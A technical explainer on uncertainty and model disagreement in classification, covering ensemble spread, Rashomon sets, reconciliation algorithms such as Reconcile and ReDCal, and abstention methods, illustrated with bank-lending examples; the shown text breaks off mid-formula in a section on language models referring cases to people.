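Held-out data can reveal shared errors only for the kinds of cases they contain. Robin Young, in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem in which checking against held-out data is useless. Each case has one feature $X$, which is 0 or 1. Every training case has $X = 0$, and its label is a fair coin flip. When $X = 1$, the label always equals a hidden bit $J$, set in advance by a single coin flip. The task is to predict the label at $X = 1$.

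The labels at $X = 0$ follow the same distribution whether $J$ is 0 or 1, so they give no information about $J$. As with the applicants without a credit history, the uncertainty stays at one bit until someone observes a label at $X = 1$. None of it is aleatoric, because anyone who knew $J$ would know the label for certain.

Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only a different kind of data would reduce. A bank that reports epistemic uncertainty as a single number can't tell from it whether to collect more ordinary loan records or to lend to a few people it would normally turn away.

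A few unusual cases in the ordinary data may not help much. Suppose one borrower in 10,000 has $X = 1$, and the labels of such borrowers match $J$ only 90% of the time. Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the original uncertainty about $J$'s effect on the label remains throughout the first 7,800 loans. Ten labels collected at $X = 1$ would remove more than 98% of that uncertainty.

In a related problem with continuous features, increasing the usual data from 2 to 32 training cases raised the epistemic uncertainty slightly, from 0.0115 to 0.0145. The extra cases gave no information about which of two hypotheses was true, but they made each hypothesis's prediction for the new case more precise, so the two predictions overlapped less.

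### What the spread of an ensemble measures

Young also proves that an ensemble's disagreement can disappear when the models learn from many related problems, even though this knowledge is still missing. For example, suppose a network trains on thousands of banks, with $J$ drawn afresh for each one, and is scored on its predictions at $X = 1$. Because a bank's $J$ can't be inferred from its data, the network minimizes its loss by predicting 50% every time. With enough training, every network in an ensemble learns to predict 50% and their disagreement falls to zero, but each bank's $J$ is still just as uncertain.

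Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks, using labels that matched $J$ 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.3681 nats. The networks' disagreement, measured by mutual information, fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 nats after 30,000. The early disagreement came from the random starting weights.

A prediction of 50% is correct for someone who doesn't know $J$. But with no disagreement between the networks, the entropy split would classify all the uncertainty as chance. The bank would treat the outcome as a coin toss that nothing could help it predict, even though a few labels at $X = 1$ would make it largely predictable. (The predicted labels might still conflict, because tiny differences around 50% are enough to flip them.)

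By contrast, a bank that trains only on its own loans has no labels at $X = 1$, so its training loss doesn't depend on what the model predicts there. Suppose a linear model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_2 = 1$ means an applicant has no credit history. Every past borrower has $x_2 = 0$, so changing $w_2$ never changes the loss. Gradient descent, the usual training method, therefore leaves $w_2$ at its random starting value.

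If the starting values have standard deviation $\alpha$, this weight adds $\alpha^2$ to the variance of the predictions for applicants without a history. The models would nearly agree about these applicants if $\alpha = 0.01$ and differ widely if $\alpha = 1$, although the bank knows equally little in both cases. A penalty on large weights would shrink $w_2$ to zero in every model, so the models would agree perfectly.

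Young's general formula covers linear models with more weights than training cases and labels without noise. For a new case $x_\star$, the variance of the predictions is

$$\alpha^2\,\|P x_\star\|^2$$

where $P x_\star$ is the part of the new case's features at right angles to all the training cases. If the plausible values of the true weights have standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2\|P x_\star\|^2$. Starting values a third as spread out as they should be therefore understate it ninefold.

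In an experiment with 60 weights and 20 training cases, Young trained groups of 256 models with values of $\alpha$ between about 0.03 and 10. The measured variance differed from the formula's value by a median of 1.9%, and it matched the true uncertainty only when $\alpha$ equaled $\tau$.

The collapse requires training that brings every model to the same best prediction, and the formula for the variance applies to a simple linear case. Young places ordinary ensembles between these two cases, and they sometimes work well. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested whether their uncertainty was higher for pictures from other collections. With ordinary ensemble training, a randomly chosen picture of a house number had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photograph about 96% of the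 time. For photographs from another large collection, the figure was 89%.

Jiménez and colleagues object that good results on such tests don't prove that a method measures missing knowledge. The results still show that disagreement can detect unfamiliar cases, but it can also fail badly, as it did in the random-action result for the five networks.

### Sampled sets and exhaustive sets

Young's theorems concern only the models that training produces, not the whole Rashomon set. No past borrower has $X = 1$, so flipping a classifier's prediction there doesn't change its error on past borrowers. If the class can label $X = 1$ independently of $X = 0$, then for every classifier in the set, the set also contains one that differs only at $X = 1$. An exhaustive search will therefore put $X = 1$ in the ambiguous region even with a tolerance of zero.

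This is consistent with the guarantee that a unanimous set matches the best classifier in the class. Classifiers that differ only at $X = 1$ tie for best on the population the data came from, so a set that contains all of them can't be unanimous at $X = 1$. The guarantee doesn't apply to a sample of trained networks.

The class also affects whether the search finds a conflict. Suppose all past borrowers had a credit history, 90% of them repaid, and the tolerance is 1%. The table shows what the bank would find for an applicant without a credit history if it used only that feature.

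| Method | Class that can treat a missing history separately | Class that ignores whether a history is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained ensemble | Agreement or conflict, depending on starting weights and penalties | Agreement |
| Exhaustive search | Conflict at any tolerance | Agreement |

Among classifiers that ignore whether a history is missing, every accurate one predicts repayment for everyone, so even a perfect search finds no conflict. Approximation error can stay hidden in the same way. A search can reveal estimation bias, however, because the class contains better models that training failed to find. On the left of the artificial curve, for example, a search over the whole class could find curves that pass through the few training points but disagree with each other between those points.

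Some faster searches implicitly restrict the class of models they consider. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) starts from one trained model and shifts its scores up or down as far as the training data allow. This needs no retraining and works even for very large models, but it applies the same log-odds shift to every case.

Suppose a model gives every applicant a score of 0.9, and 90% of the bank's 10,000 past borrowers repaid. If a shifted model must keep at least a fifth of the original's likelihood (the probability that a model gives to the observed labels), the score for an applicant without a history can move only between about 0.89 and 0.91. The method would report almost no doubt about this applicant, because the same shift must apply to everyone and the data on past borrowers limit it in a way that they do not limit the full Rashomon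 set.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, search specifically for disagreement on unfamiliar cases. In their example, the training photos show cows only on grass and camels only on sand. A classifier that recognizes animals and one that recognizes backgrounds would both label these photos correctly, but they would disagree about a cow in the desert. Ordinary training tends to find the simpler rule, and repeated runs often find the same one.

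Lee and colleagues train a network with two outputs. Both must predict the training labels correctly, but their predictions on a separate set of unlabeled photos should be statistically independent. In one test, the training photos showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, while the unlabeled photos included all four combinations of bird and background. Lee and colleagues then used a few labels to choose the better output, which was 82.4% accurate on the combination where it did worst. The better of two ordinary ensemble members, chosen the same way, was only 36.0% accurate on its worst combination, so both members were probably relying on the background.

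This search works only if the developer has examples of the unfamiliar cases, though they don't need labels. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that the usual definition of the Rashomon set does not account for cases outside the training population. A bank that measures ambiguity on its past borrowers will miss unreliable predictions for applicants without a credit history, because its data includes none. To find such predictions, the bank has to run the flip search for one of these applicants.

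### The cost of a flexible class

If a class of classifiers is flexible enough to assign any label to any point, every point without data is ambiguous. For example, if past borrowers who earned \$50,000 and \$50,002 all repaid, the class contains a classifier that rejects only people who earn \$50,001. That classifier makes no mistakes on the records, so an applicant with that income is as ambiguous as one without a credit history. When features are exact numbers, almost every new applicant is a point without data, so the bank would have to withhold nearly every prediction.

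El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) show in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that avoiding errors sometimes requires withholding predictions. They prove that if a class of classifiers contains one that is always right, no error-free system can cover more cases than the one that predicts only when all the classifiers consistent with the training data agree. For a finite class, the share of withheld cases shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of training cases. For an infinite class, the system may have to withhold every prediction.

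This can happen even with linear classifiers. Suppose all cases lie on a circle and all the training labels are positive. A straight line can separate any one new point from all the training points, so a linear classifier can fit the training labels and still label the new point negative. More data doesn't help, because a line can separate the next new point in the same way. For more favorable data, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that linear classifiers can cover a growing share of cases without errors.

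To predict the outcome of a new case, the bank therefore has to assume that the case resembles some past cases. It might require a classifier to give everyone in the same \$1,000 income bracket the same label. The applicant who earns \$50,001 then shares a bracket with borrowers who repaid, and changing that bracket's label would misclassify those borrowers.

With brackets or groups in place, the bank still needs to distinguish small groups it knows about from groups it has never seen. A fixed tolerance on the error rate doesn't do this, but Löhr and colleagues use a threshold that can. They count a model as plausible if its likelihood is at least a share $\alpha$ of the best model's. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the scale of the starting weights.)

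As with a Bayesian posterior, 50 repayments in a group rule out a model that predicts default there. A model that predicts default in a group with no past borrowers stays in the set, because that prediction doesn't change its likelihood. For groups with mixed outcomes, setting $\alpha$ to about 0.14 keeps models that predict either label when the repayment rate is within about two standard errors of 50%, regardless of group size.

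With neural networks, Löhr and colleagues can only approximate this set. Ordinary ensemble members cluster near the best fit, so the researchers start each network with a strong bias toward a different label and stop training at different likelihoods. A wider set was more likely to contain the true probabilities but worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Widening the set by lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.2 reduced the chance that a picture of a house number had higher uncertainty than a CIFAR-10 photograph from 95% to 58% (50% is chance). The less accurate networks in the wider sets also disagreed about familiar photographs, so disagreement was a less reliable sign that a picture was unfamiliar.

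Routine data preparation can hide the choice of which cases count as similar. Banks often fill in missing entries with the average. If a bank does this for applicants without a credit history and doesn't record that the entry was missing, those applicants look exactly like borrowers with an average history. Thousands of past loans then seem to support the predictions for them, and even an exhaustive search over the most flexible class of models would find as much agreement about these applicants as about borrowers who really have an average history.

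## The view that disagreement shows which model to correct

When two models give the same borrowers clearly different chances of repaying, at least one must be wrong, and the bank may be able to find out which by checking how many of those borrowers repaid. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Reconcile. They argue that people who accept the same data can't go on disagreeing about the probabilities for a large share of cases, because the disagreement shows how to improve at least one of their models. On this view, a bank can look for errors in the ambiguous region. It still can't find a mistake that all its models share by comparing them.

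### Two rounds of Reconcile

Reconcile compares scores, not labels, and measures accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's score and the outcome:

$$B(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a + label and 0 for a − label. A lower Brier score is better, and predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected score.

The developer chooses a gap $d$ between scores that counts as a disagreement and a share $s$ of cases that is small enough to ignore. Reconcile then works as follows:

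1. Collect the cases on which the two scores differ by more than $d$. Stop if these are less than a share $s$ of all cases.
2. Split them into those where the first model's score is higher and those where the second's is.
3. In each group, compare each model's average score with the observed rate, the share of cases with a + label.
4. Find the model and group with the largest error, measured as the group's share of all cases times the squared difference from the observed rate. Shift all of that model's scores in that group so that their average equals the observed rate.
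5. Return to the first step.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 past borrowers and two models that agree about 8,000 of them. The table shows the other 2,000.

| Borrowers | Model 1 | Model 2 | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Second 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the first group, Model 1 is off by 0.3 and Model 2 by 0.1, so Reconcile raises Model 1's score from 0.3 to 0.6. This lowers Model 1's Brier score within the group from $0.6 \times 0.7^2 + 0.4 \times 0.3^2 = 0.33$ to $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. With a threshold of 0.5, Model 1 now approves all 1,000 borrowers instead of rejecting them, so it is wrong about the 400 who didn't repay rather than the 600 who did.

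The next round makes the same correction to Model 2 in the second group. The models' scores then differ by 0.1 in both groups, so with $d = 0.2$ the process stops. The two models started with equal Brier scores, and both have improved. The cases had to be split into groups because both models' scores average 0.5 over all 2,000 borrowers.

### Why the corrections must end

Suppose a model's average score in a group is too low by $\Delta$ (or too high, if $\Delta$ is negative). For a case with score $f$ and outcome $y$, adding $\Delta$ to the score reduces the squared error by

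$$(f-y)^2 - (f+\Delta-y)^2 = 2\Delta(y-f) - \Delta^2$$

The average of $y - f$ over the group is $\Delta$, so the average reduction is $2\Delta^2 - \Delta^2 = \Delta^2$. If the group makes up a share $w$ of all cases, the overall Brier score falls by exactly $w\Delta^2$. In the example, this is $0.1 \times 0.3^2 = 0.009$.

The reduction can't be tiny while the models still disagree a lot:

1. The disputed cases are at least a share $s$ of the total, so the larger of the two groups has at least $s/2$.
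2. In that group, one model's scores are all more than $d$ above the other's. Their averages therefore differ by more than $d$, and at least one average is more than $d/2$ from the observed rate.
3. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by at least $(s/2)(d/2)^2 = sd^2/8$.

A Brier score can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end. With $d = 0.2$ and $s = 5\%$, each one lowers a Brier score by at least 0.00025. Two models that start at 0.2 could therefore go through at most 1,600 rounds. (The limit that Roth and colleagues prove is twice as high, because they round each correction.)

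There is an even simpler way to see that two equally accurate models that disagree can't both be the best possible. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use an identity for the model $\bar f$ that averages two models' scores:

$$B(\bar f) = \frac{B(f_1) + B(f_2)}{2} - \frac{D}{4}$$

$D$ is the average squared difference between the two models' scores. Among the 2,000 disputed borrowers, each original model has a Brier score of 0.29 and $D$ is $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so the averaged model has a Brier score of $0.29 - 0.16/4 = 0.25$. The corrected models do slightly better, at 0.245. Averaging doesn't require outcome data, but it gives every disputed borrower a score of 0.5, which doesn't help decide whether to lend.

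According to Roth and colleagues, this is consistent with the finding that equally good models often conflict, because such conflicts arise when a developer has to stay within a hypothesis class, and Reconcile can leave it. In practice, the bank must then keep running both models, because it has to compare their scores to tell whether a correction applies to a new applicant. A bank that has to use a simple scorecard may not be able to deploy the corrected model.

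Eaton and colleagues also use the identity to show when separately trained models will agree without any correction. One case is stacking, which trains $k$ models and combines them by linear regression. The expected value of $D$ between two such combinations is at most four times the expected reduction in error from doubling $k$. If going from 50 models to 100 lowers the error by 0.001, $D$ is at most 0.004 on average, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.06. But the combinations can agree and still be inaccurate. If only one candidate model in a million is any good, doubling $k$ from 50 hardly lowers the error, so the combinations agree even though $k$ is far too small for them to be accurate.

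### Agreement on the wrong probability

Roth and colleagues say that Reconcile guarantees agreement but not truth. They give the example of a forecaster who knows only the date. If it rains on half of all days, the forecaster can't tell whether every day has a 50% chance of rain or each day's weather was fixed in advance.

The example of 100 points with four best linear classifiers shows how this can go wrong even when the features determine the label. Classifiers A and D disagree at (0, 0), where D wrongly predicts +, and at (1, 1), where A wrongly predicts +. If the predictions are treated as scores of 0 and 1, A has the higher score at one point and D at the other. Reconcile therefore examines the two conflicts separately, and both classifiers end up perfect.

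With A and B, Reconcile instead groups the 50 points at (1, 0) and (1, 1), because A predicts + and B predicts − at both. Half of these points have the label +, so both classifiers end up giving all 50 a score of 0.5. Their Brier scores fall from 0.25 to 0.125, but splitting the uncertainty by entropy would now wrongly attribute all of it to chance. Of the six possible pairs, two lead to the correct rule and four lead to this error.

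Reconcile also needs enough outcomes to estimate the true rate. With 1,000 borrowers, an observed rate of 60% is accurate to within about three percentage points, which is enough to choose between scores of 0.3 and 0.7. With ten borrowers, the margin is about 30 points, which is too wide to choose between them. The outcomes should come from cases that neither model was trained on.

The formal guarantee needs far more data than this. With $d = 0.2$ and $s = 5\%$, Roth and colleagues' formula requires more than 50 million fresh cases for 95% confidence that the final models disagree on less than 10% of the population. This number doesn't depend on how complex the models are. Roth and colleagues also show that one set of fresh data can be used for many challenges to the same model. Each successful challenge lowers the model's Brier score, so only a limited number can succeed.

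### Better probabilities and worse decisions

A correction shifts the scores of a whole group by the same amount, which can be wrong for some of its members. Suppose the first 1,000 borrowers in the example consist of 500 with a repayment rate of 90% and 500 with a rate of 30%. Model 1's score of 0.3 was right for the second 500. Raising it to 0.6 makes it match the group's average repayment rate, but the bank will now approve borrowers like the second 500, most of whom won't repay.

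*Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) proves that such a correction can make decisions worse overall. In a version of the paper's example, half of the applicants never repay and half always do.

| | Score for those who never repay | Score for those who always repay | Brier score | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 50% |
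| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 100% |
| Model 1 after Reconcile | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 100% |

Model 1's scores average 0.3, and half of the applicants repay, so Reconcile adds 0.2 to both scores. The two models then agree perfectly and Model 1's Brier score improves, but Model 1 approves everyone who will default and rejects everyone who would repay.

Their alternative, ReDCal, finds the cases where the two models lead to different actions and corrects the worse model on them. It then groups those cases by the action the corrected model leads to and adjusts that model's scores until the averages match the observed rates. In the example, the decisions conflict only for those who never repay. ReDCal lowers Model 2's score for them from 0.6 to 0, so both models reject everyone and are wrong half the time. That error rate is still poor, but Model 2 has improved and Model 1 hasn't got worse. Du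 and colleagues prove that the developer can make any increase in the loss from decisions as small as desired.

One test of ReDCal used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with randomly generated losses for ten possible actions. Another used pictures of skin lesions, where the choice was whether to treat the patient and the losses combined medical knowledge with random noise. In both tests, ReDCal reduced the loss from decisions on new cases more than Reconcile did, but Reconcile improved the Brier score more. A developer who knows how the bank will use the scores therefore has good reason to include those decisions in the correction.

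### How reconciliation works on real data

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran Reconcile 4,517 times on pairs of models from five sources: COMPAS, the Adult census data, German credit records, a more recent American census survey and a set of local crime statistics. In each pair, the two models' predictions differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5% of cases. They used a fifth of each data set to make the corrections and another fifth to test the results.

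Reconcile always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. It almost always removed every difference above 0.2 between the models' predictions, and Brier scores generally improved. However, predictions that differ by 0.2 or less can still fall on opposite sides of a threshold. The original models' Brier scores could also differ by as much as 0.05, more than five times the improvement from a correction in the worked example. Some of the disagreements may therefore have arisen because one model was worse.

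To combine more than two models, Behzad and colleagues reconciled a pair, kept one of the results and reconciled it with the next model. The final model's Brier score was 0.032 lower than a majority vote's and 0.012 lower than a randomly chosen model's. But when the task was to predict a number, they averaged the predictions instead of taking a vote, and averaging gave an error 0.130 lower than repeated reconciliation. The result of reconciliation also depended on the order of the models, with one order giving a final score of 0.155 on the Adult data and another giving 0.146.

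Repeated reconciliation worked well even with bad models. When Behzad and colleagues replaced models with random guessers, two or three were enough to ruin the majority vote, while the reconciled model stayed accurate until no good model was left. In another test, they replaced one model's scores for a racial minority with random numbers, and Reconcile made that model almost as accurate for the group as the other model. They also proved that the two final Brier scores can differ by at most $4d + 3s$. At their settings this bound is 0.95, almost the whole range of the Brier score, so the evidence for robustness comes from the experiments.

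*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also found that Reconcile usually settles disputes, but that some people's predictions stay disputed and the outcome depends on which rival model Reconcile uses.

### Correcting labels, neighborhoods and pairs

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose three repairs for a whole set of good models.

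Outlier correction finds cases whose label strongly contradicts the models' average score. In the training data, it flips these labels, and the developer can then retrain the models. In the held-out data used for corrections, it replaces them with the average score. This helps if the labels were recorded incorrectly, but a surprising outcome may be real. If 90% of a group repaid, relabeling the other 10% would make the models too confident about the group. Relabeling could also remove evidence of a mistake that the models share. In the earlier variant with only ten points at (1, 1), which every accurate linear classifier got wrong, outlier correction would flip those points' correct labels.

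Local patching corrects one model at a time, so it can find a mistake that all the models share. For each new case, it looks at the most similar held-out cases and checks whether the model's scores for them are mostly too low or mostly too high. If so, it shifts the new case's score by the average of the errors in that direction, provided that the same shift doesn't worsen the Brier score on those held-out cases.

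Pairwise reconciliation adapts Reconcile. It starts with the pairs of models that differ most and shifts the worse model's predictions toward a mix of the observed rate and the average score of the whole set of models. It keeps a shift only if the Brier score on the disputed held-out cases improves enough. It then applies that shift to new cases on which the same two models disagree in the same direction.

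Haghighat and colleagues tested the repairs on four data sets with 25 models each and averaged the results over ten random splits. Each cell in the table gives the percentage change in accuracy, then in disagreement, compared with averaging the 25 models' scores. Disagreement is the share of cases on which two models' scores differ by more than 0.05, averaged over all pairs.

| Data | Local patching | Pairwise reconciliation | All three repairs |
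|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.5 / −40 | +0.3 / −99.7 | +0.3 / −98.8 |
| COMPAS | −1.8 / −19 | −0.7 / −99.8 | −0.7 / −99.0 |
| Moving home | −0.8 / −21 | +1.0 / −91 | +0.9 / −88 |
| Long commutes | −4.2 / −22 | +2.6 / −96 | +2.4 / −96 |

Pairwise reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement, but accuracy changed little and fell slightly on COMPAS. The models came to agree partly because the method moves their predictions toward their average. A bank that uses disagreement as a warning should therefore record the ambiguous region before reconciling its models, because reconciliation will mostly remove the warning whether or not it improves the predictions.

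Haghighat and colleagues note that pairwise reconciliation doesn't correct biases the models share, and they recommend adding local patching to correct them. As evidence, they report that patching lowered the average absolute difference between a score and the outcomes of similar cases by 14% on Adult. But making scores more extreme can also lower this difference. If 80% of similar cases have a + label, a score of 0.8 gives an average difference of 0.32, while a score of 1 gives only 0.2. A majority vote, which corrects no model, lowered the difference by 24%.

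Local patching can produce such extreme scores. Suppose a model gives an applicant and five similar borrowers a score of 0.5 each, and four of the five borrowers repaid. The score was too low by 0.5 for each of those four. If four out of five is enough to trigger a correction, the applicant's score rises to 1, although only 80% of the similar borrowers repaid. The correction passes the check because the neighbors' Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Haghighat and colleagues suggest that patching alone may have lowered accuracy because they used only five neighbors.

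### When to correct the model and when to withhold

In a flagged region, the bank can withhold decisions or improve the model. The better choice depends mainly on what the bank knows about similar people.

| Two models' scores | Known outcomes | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 600 of 1,000 repaid | Correct the first model |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 50 of 50 repaid | Correct the first model |
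| 0.48 and 0.52 | 1,040 of 2,000 repaid | Withhold, or look for a new feature |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | None | Withhold for now and collect outcomes |

In the first two cases, the bank already has the evidence to resolve the disagreement, so withholding the prediction would waste it. Reconcile might miss the second group if that group makes up less than the share $s$ of all borrowers, but a developer can check it separately. In the third case, the outcome is close to a coin toss, so correcting the scores would hardly help. In the fourth, neither Reconcile nor any of the three repairs can show which model is right.

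Roth and colleagues accept that some disagreements will remain, and imagine a man called Kasey, one of the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using the prediction more favorable to the person, which is practical if there are few of them. Using the favorable prediction also lets a lender learn whether the applicant repays.

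## What happens when flagged predictions are withheld or reviewed

When a bank's models disagree and it can't resolve the disagreement, it can withhold the prediction or pass the case to a person. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many predictions it affects and how many of those are wrong. In published tests, predictions are wrong much more often when the models disagree, often close to half the time. But when the models disagree on only a few cases, most of a model's errors occur in cases where they agree.

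### A vote with a significance test

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proposed an early method for neural networks. The developer trains several networks that differ only in their random seeds, or in which single case is missing from the training data, and counts each network's predicted label as a vote. The ensemble returns the winning label only if its lead is unlikely to be due to chance, based on a statistical test. The test computes the probability of a vote at least this lopsided if the two leading labels were equally common among all the networks the training procedure could produce. If that probability is above 5%, the ensemble abstains.

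With five networks, even a unanimous vote fails the test, because five coin tosses all land on the same side 6.25% of the time. With ten networks, the leading label needs at least nine votes, and with 20 it needs at least 15. Black and colleagues prove that, for any given case, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning a label other than the one the training procedure produces most often.

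The experiments used five tabular and two image data sets. Among 24 single networks for the German credit records, at least two gave different labels on 57% of the test cases, compared with 4% to 10% on the other data sets. No two ensembles of ten or more networks gave conflicting labels for the same case. Ensembles of 20 networks withheld 17% of the German credit predictions and between 1% and 4% on the other data sets.

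The accuracy figures for selective ensembles count each withheld prediction as an error, so comparing them with the accuracy of an ordinary majority vote shows how often the vote would have been right on the withheld cases. On the Adult census data, for example, the majority vote was right on 84.2% of cases and the selective ensemble on 83.0%, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. The ensemble withheld predictions on 2.4% of cases, so the vote was right on about half of those. The table gives the same calculation for four data sets, using 20 networks trained with different random seeds. The results are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

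| Data | Withheld | Vote's error on withheld cases | Vote's error on the rest | Share of all errors withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 16.5% | 50% | 20% | 32% |
| Adult | 2.4% | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Taiwanese credit | 2.3% | 48% | 17% | 6% |
| Warfarin doses | 3.1% | 42% | 31% | 4% |

The withheld predictions were barely more accurate than coin tosses, so the developer loses little by withholding them. But on three of the four data sets, more than 90% of the errors were in predictions the ensemble still made, because networks that differ only in their seeds make many of the same mistakes.

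The number of withheld cases also depends on the number of networks. The test measures uncertainty about which label is more common, and training more networks can remove that uncertainty even if they still disagree. With 10,000 networks, a split of 51% to 49% would pass the test, and the ensemble would return a label that nearly half of its networks did not predict.

### Abstention by self-consistency

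Cooper and colleagues object that this kind of ensemble doesn't address the arbitrariness that worries them. Their own method abstains when self-consistency is below a fixed threshold, 0.75 in their main tests. At that threshold, with 101 classifiers trained on bootstrap samples, at least 87 must agree before the system makes a prediction. Training more classifiers would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't lower the threshold.

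The next table shows results for two data sets. One of them, Old Adult, is an older version of the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000.

| Data and classifier | Group | Withheld | Average error of one classifier | Vote's error on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, random forests | non-white | 54% | 37% | 23% |
| COMPAS, random forests | white | 54% | 36% | 24% |
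| COMPAS, logistic regression | non-white | 23% | 33% | 28% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | white | 22% | 33% | 29% |
| Old Adult, random forests | women | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Old Adult, random forests | men | 28% | 21% | 11% |

On Old Adult, the error rate was close to 40% among the withheld cases and 8% among the rest. On COMPAS, reducing the error rate to about 23% required withholding more than half of the predictions. By a rough calculation, about two thirds of a single forest's errors were among the withheld cases. Withholding the same number of cases at random would have caught 54% of the errors, so the flags did only somewhat better than chance.

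Some of the improvement comes from voting, because the table compares a single classifier with a vote of 101. Cooper and colleagues also tried a two-stage version, in which each of the 101 voters is itself a majority vote of 51 classifiers. On COMPAS, this version withheld only 11% of the forests' predictions, and its error on the rest was 30% to 32%. It withheld fewer because combining classifiers averages out much of their disagreement, though this adds no information about the people whose predictions are no longer withheld.

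### Checking nearby points as well

Both methods look only at the case itself. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* also checks what happens when the case changes slightly. In its example, ten models all accept a university applicant called Mary but split five to five on Mike, whose grade average is 0.01 lower. If the models voted only on Mary, her prediction would look as safe as one for an applicant far from any decision boundary.

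The method works as follows:

1. Train 25 decision trees on bootstrap samples of the training data.
2. Create 99 artificial points near the case. Each lies at a random position on the line between the case and one of its ten nearest neighbors in the training data.
3. Let every tree predict the label of all 100 points, which gives a table of 2,500 predictions.
4. Compute one score for agreement between trees and another for the stability of each tree's predictions around the case.

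Both scores use Gwet's AC1, a statistic that measures agreement between raters and corrects for chance:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs that agree. With two labels, the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of all predictions that are +. The first score pairs two trees' predictions for the same point, and the second pairs one tree's predictions for two different points. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

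Suppose 13 trees predict + for all 100 points and the other 12 predict − for all of them. The agreement score between trees is about −0.04, but the stability score is 1 because each tree makes the same prediction for every point. If instead all the trees predict + for the same 50 points and − for the other 50, the agreement score is 1 and the stability score is about −0.01. The paper counts a score above 0.5 as high, so the two scores, each high or low, give four diagnoses.

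| Agreement between trees | Stability around the case | Diagnosis | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The prediction is robust | Use it |
| Low | High | The trees draw their boundaries in different places | Collect more labels in the disputed area |
| Low | Low | The trees disagree and each is unstable | Abstain, or ask a person |
| High | Low | The trees agree on a boundary that runs through the area | Look for new features, or ask an expert |

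In a set of heart failure records, all the flagged patients fell into the last category. The paper concludes that these may be true borderline cases for a doctor and that retraining the model wouldn't help.

Some of the diagnoses are less certain than the table suggests. The paper describes the second one as epistemic uncertainty, yet many points in its artificial data received this diagnosis because two rings of points overlap by design. More labels might help the trees agree on a boundary, but they couldn't make the outcomes in the overlap predictable. Also, if an applicant is unusual, even the ten nearest neighbors can be quite different from that person, so a change of label on the way to one of them isn't necessarily a sign of fragility.

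To test abstention, the researchers made predictions with a single tuned decision tree and ordered the cases by the two new scores together. They withheld the most ambiguous cases first and measured accuracy on the rest, averaged over every share withheld from none to all. They compared this ordering with five others: by self-consistency, by the entropy of the single tree's scores, by each new score alone, and at random. The table gives each method's average rank, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

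| Ranking method | 17 real data sets | 15 artificial data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores together | 1.97 | 2.47 |
| Agreement between trees | 2.71 | 2.87 |
| Stability around the case | 2.79 | 2.70 |
| Self-consistency | 3.24 | 3.23 |
| Entropy | 5.06 | 4.47 |
| Random | 5.24 | 5.27 |

The combined ranking was significantly better than entropy and random withholding, but its advantages over self-consistency and over each of the two scores it combines were not statistically significant. It beat self-consistency on 11 of the real data sets and lost on 6. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time.

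Neither the combined ranking nor self-consistency did better on every data set. On the heart failure records, average accuracy was 90% with the combined ranking and 81% with self-consistency, which was worse than the 84% from random withholding. For wine quality ratings, self-consistency reached 78% and the combined ranking 71%. The COMPAS result is hard to use because even random withholding gave 99% accuracy, compared with about two thirds in other studies, so a feature probably revealed the outcome. Because these results are mixed, the extra 99 points per case may be more useful for explaining why a prediction is doubtful than for finding more errors.

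### Language models that refer cases to people

Banerjee and colleagues applied similar ideas to language models. They fine-tuned two small, older models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether a film review is positive and whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also used the language model T0 to classify bank customers and census records, with each table row written out as text. For each combination of model and task, they kept 100 fine-tuned versions whose error was within three percentage points of the best one's.

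Their system refers a case to a person if its consistency is below a threshold. Consistency is

$$c(x) = \left|\bar f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \text{average of } \left|f_k(x) - f_k(v)\right|$$

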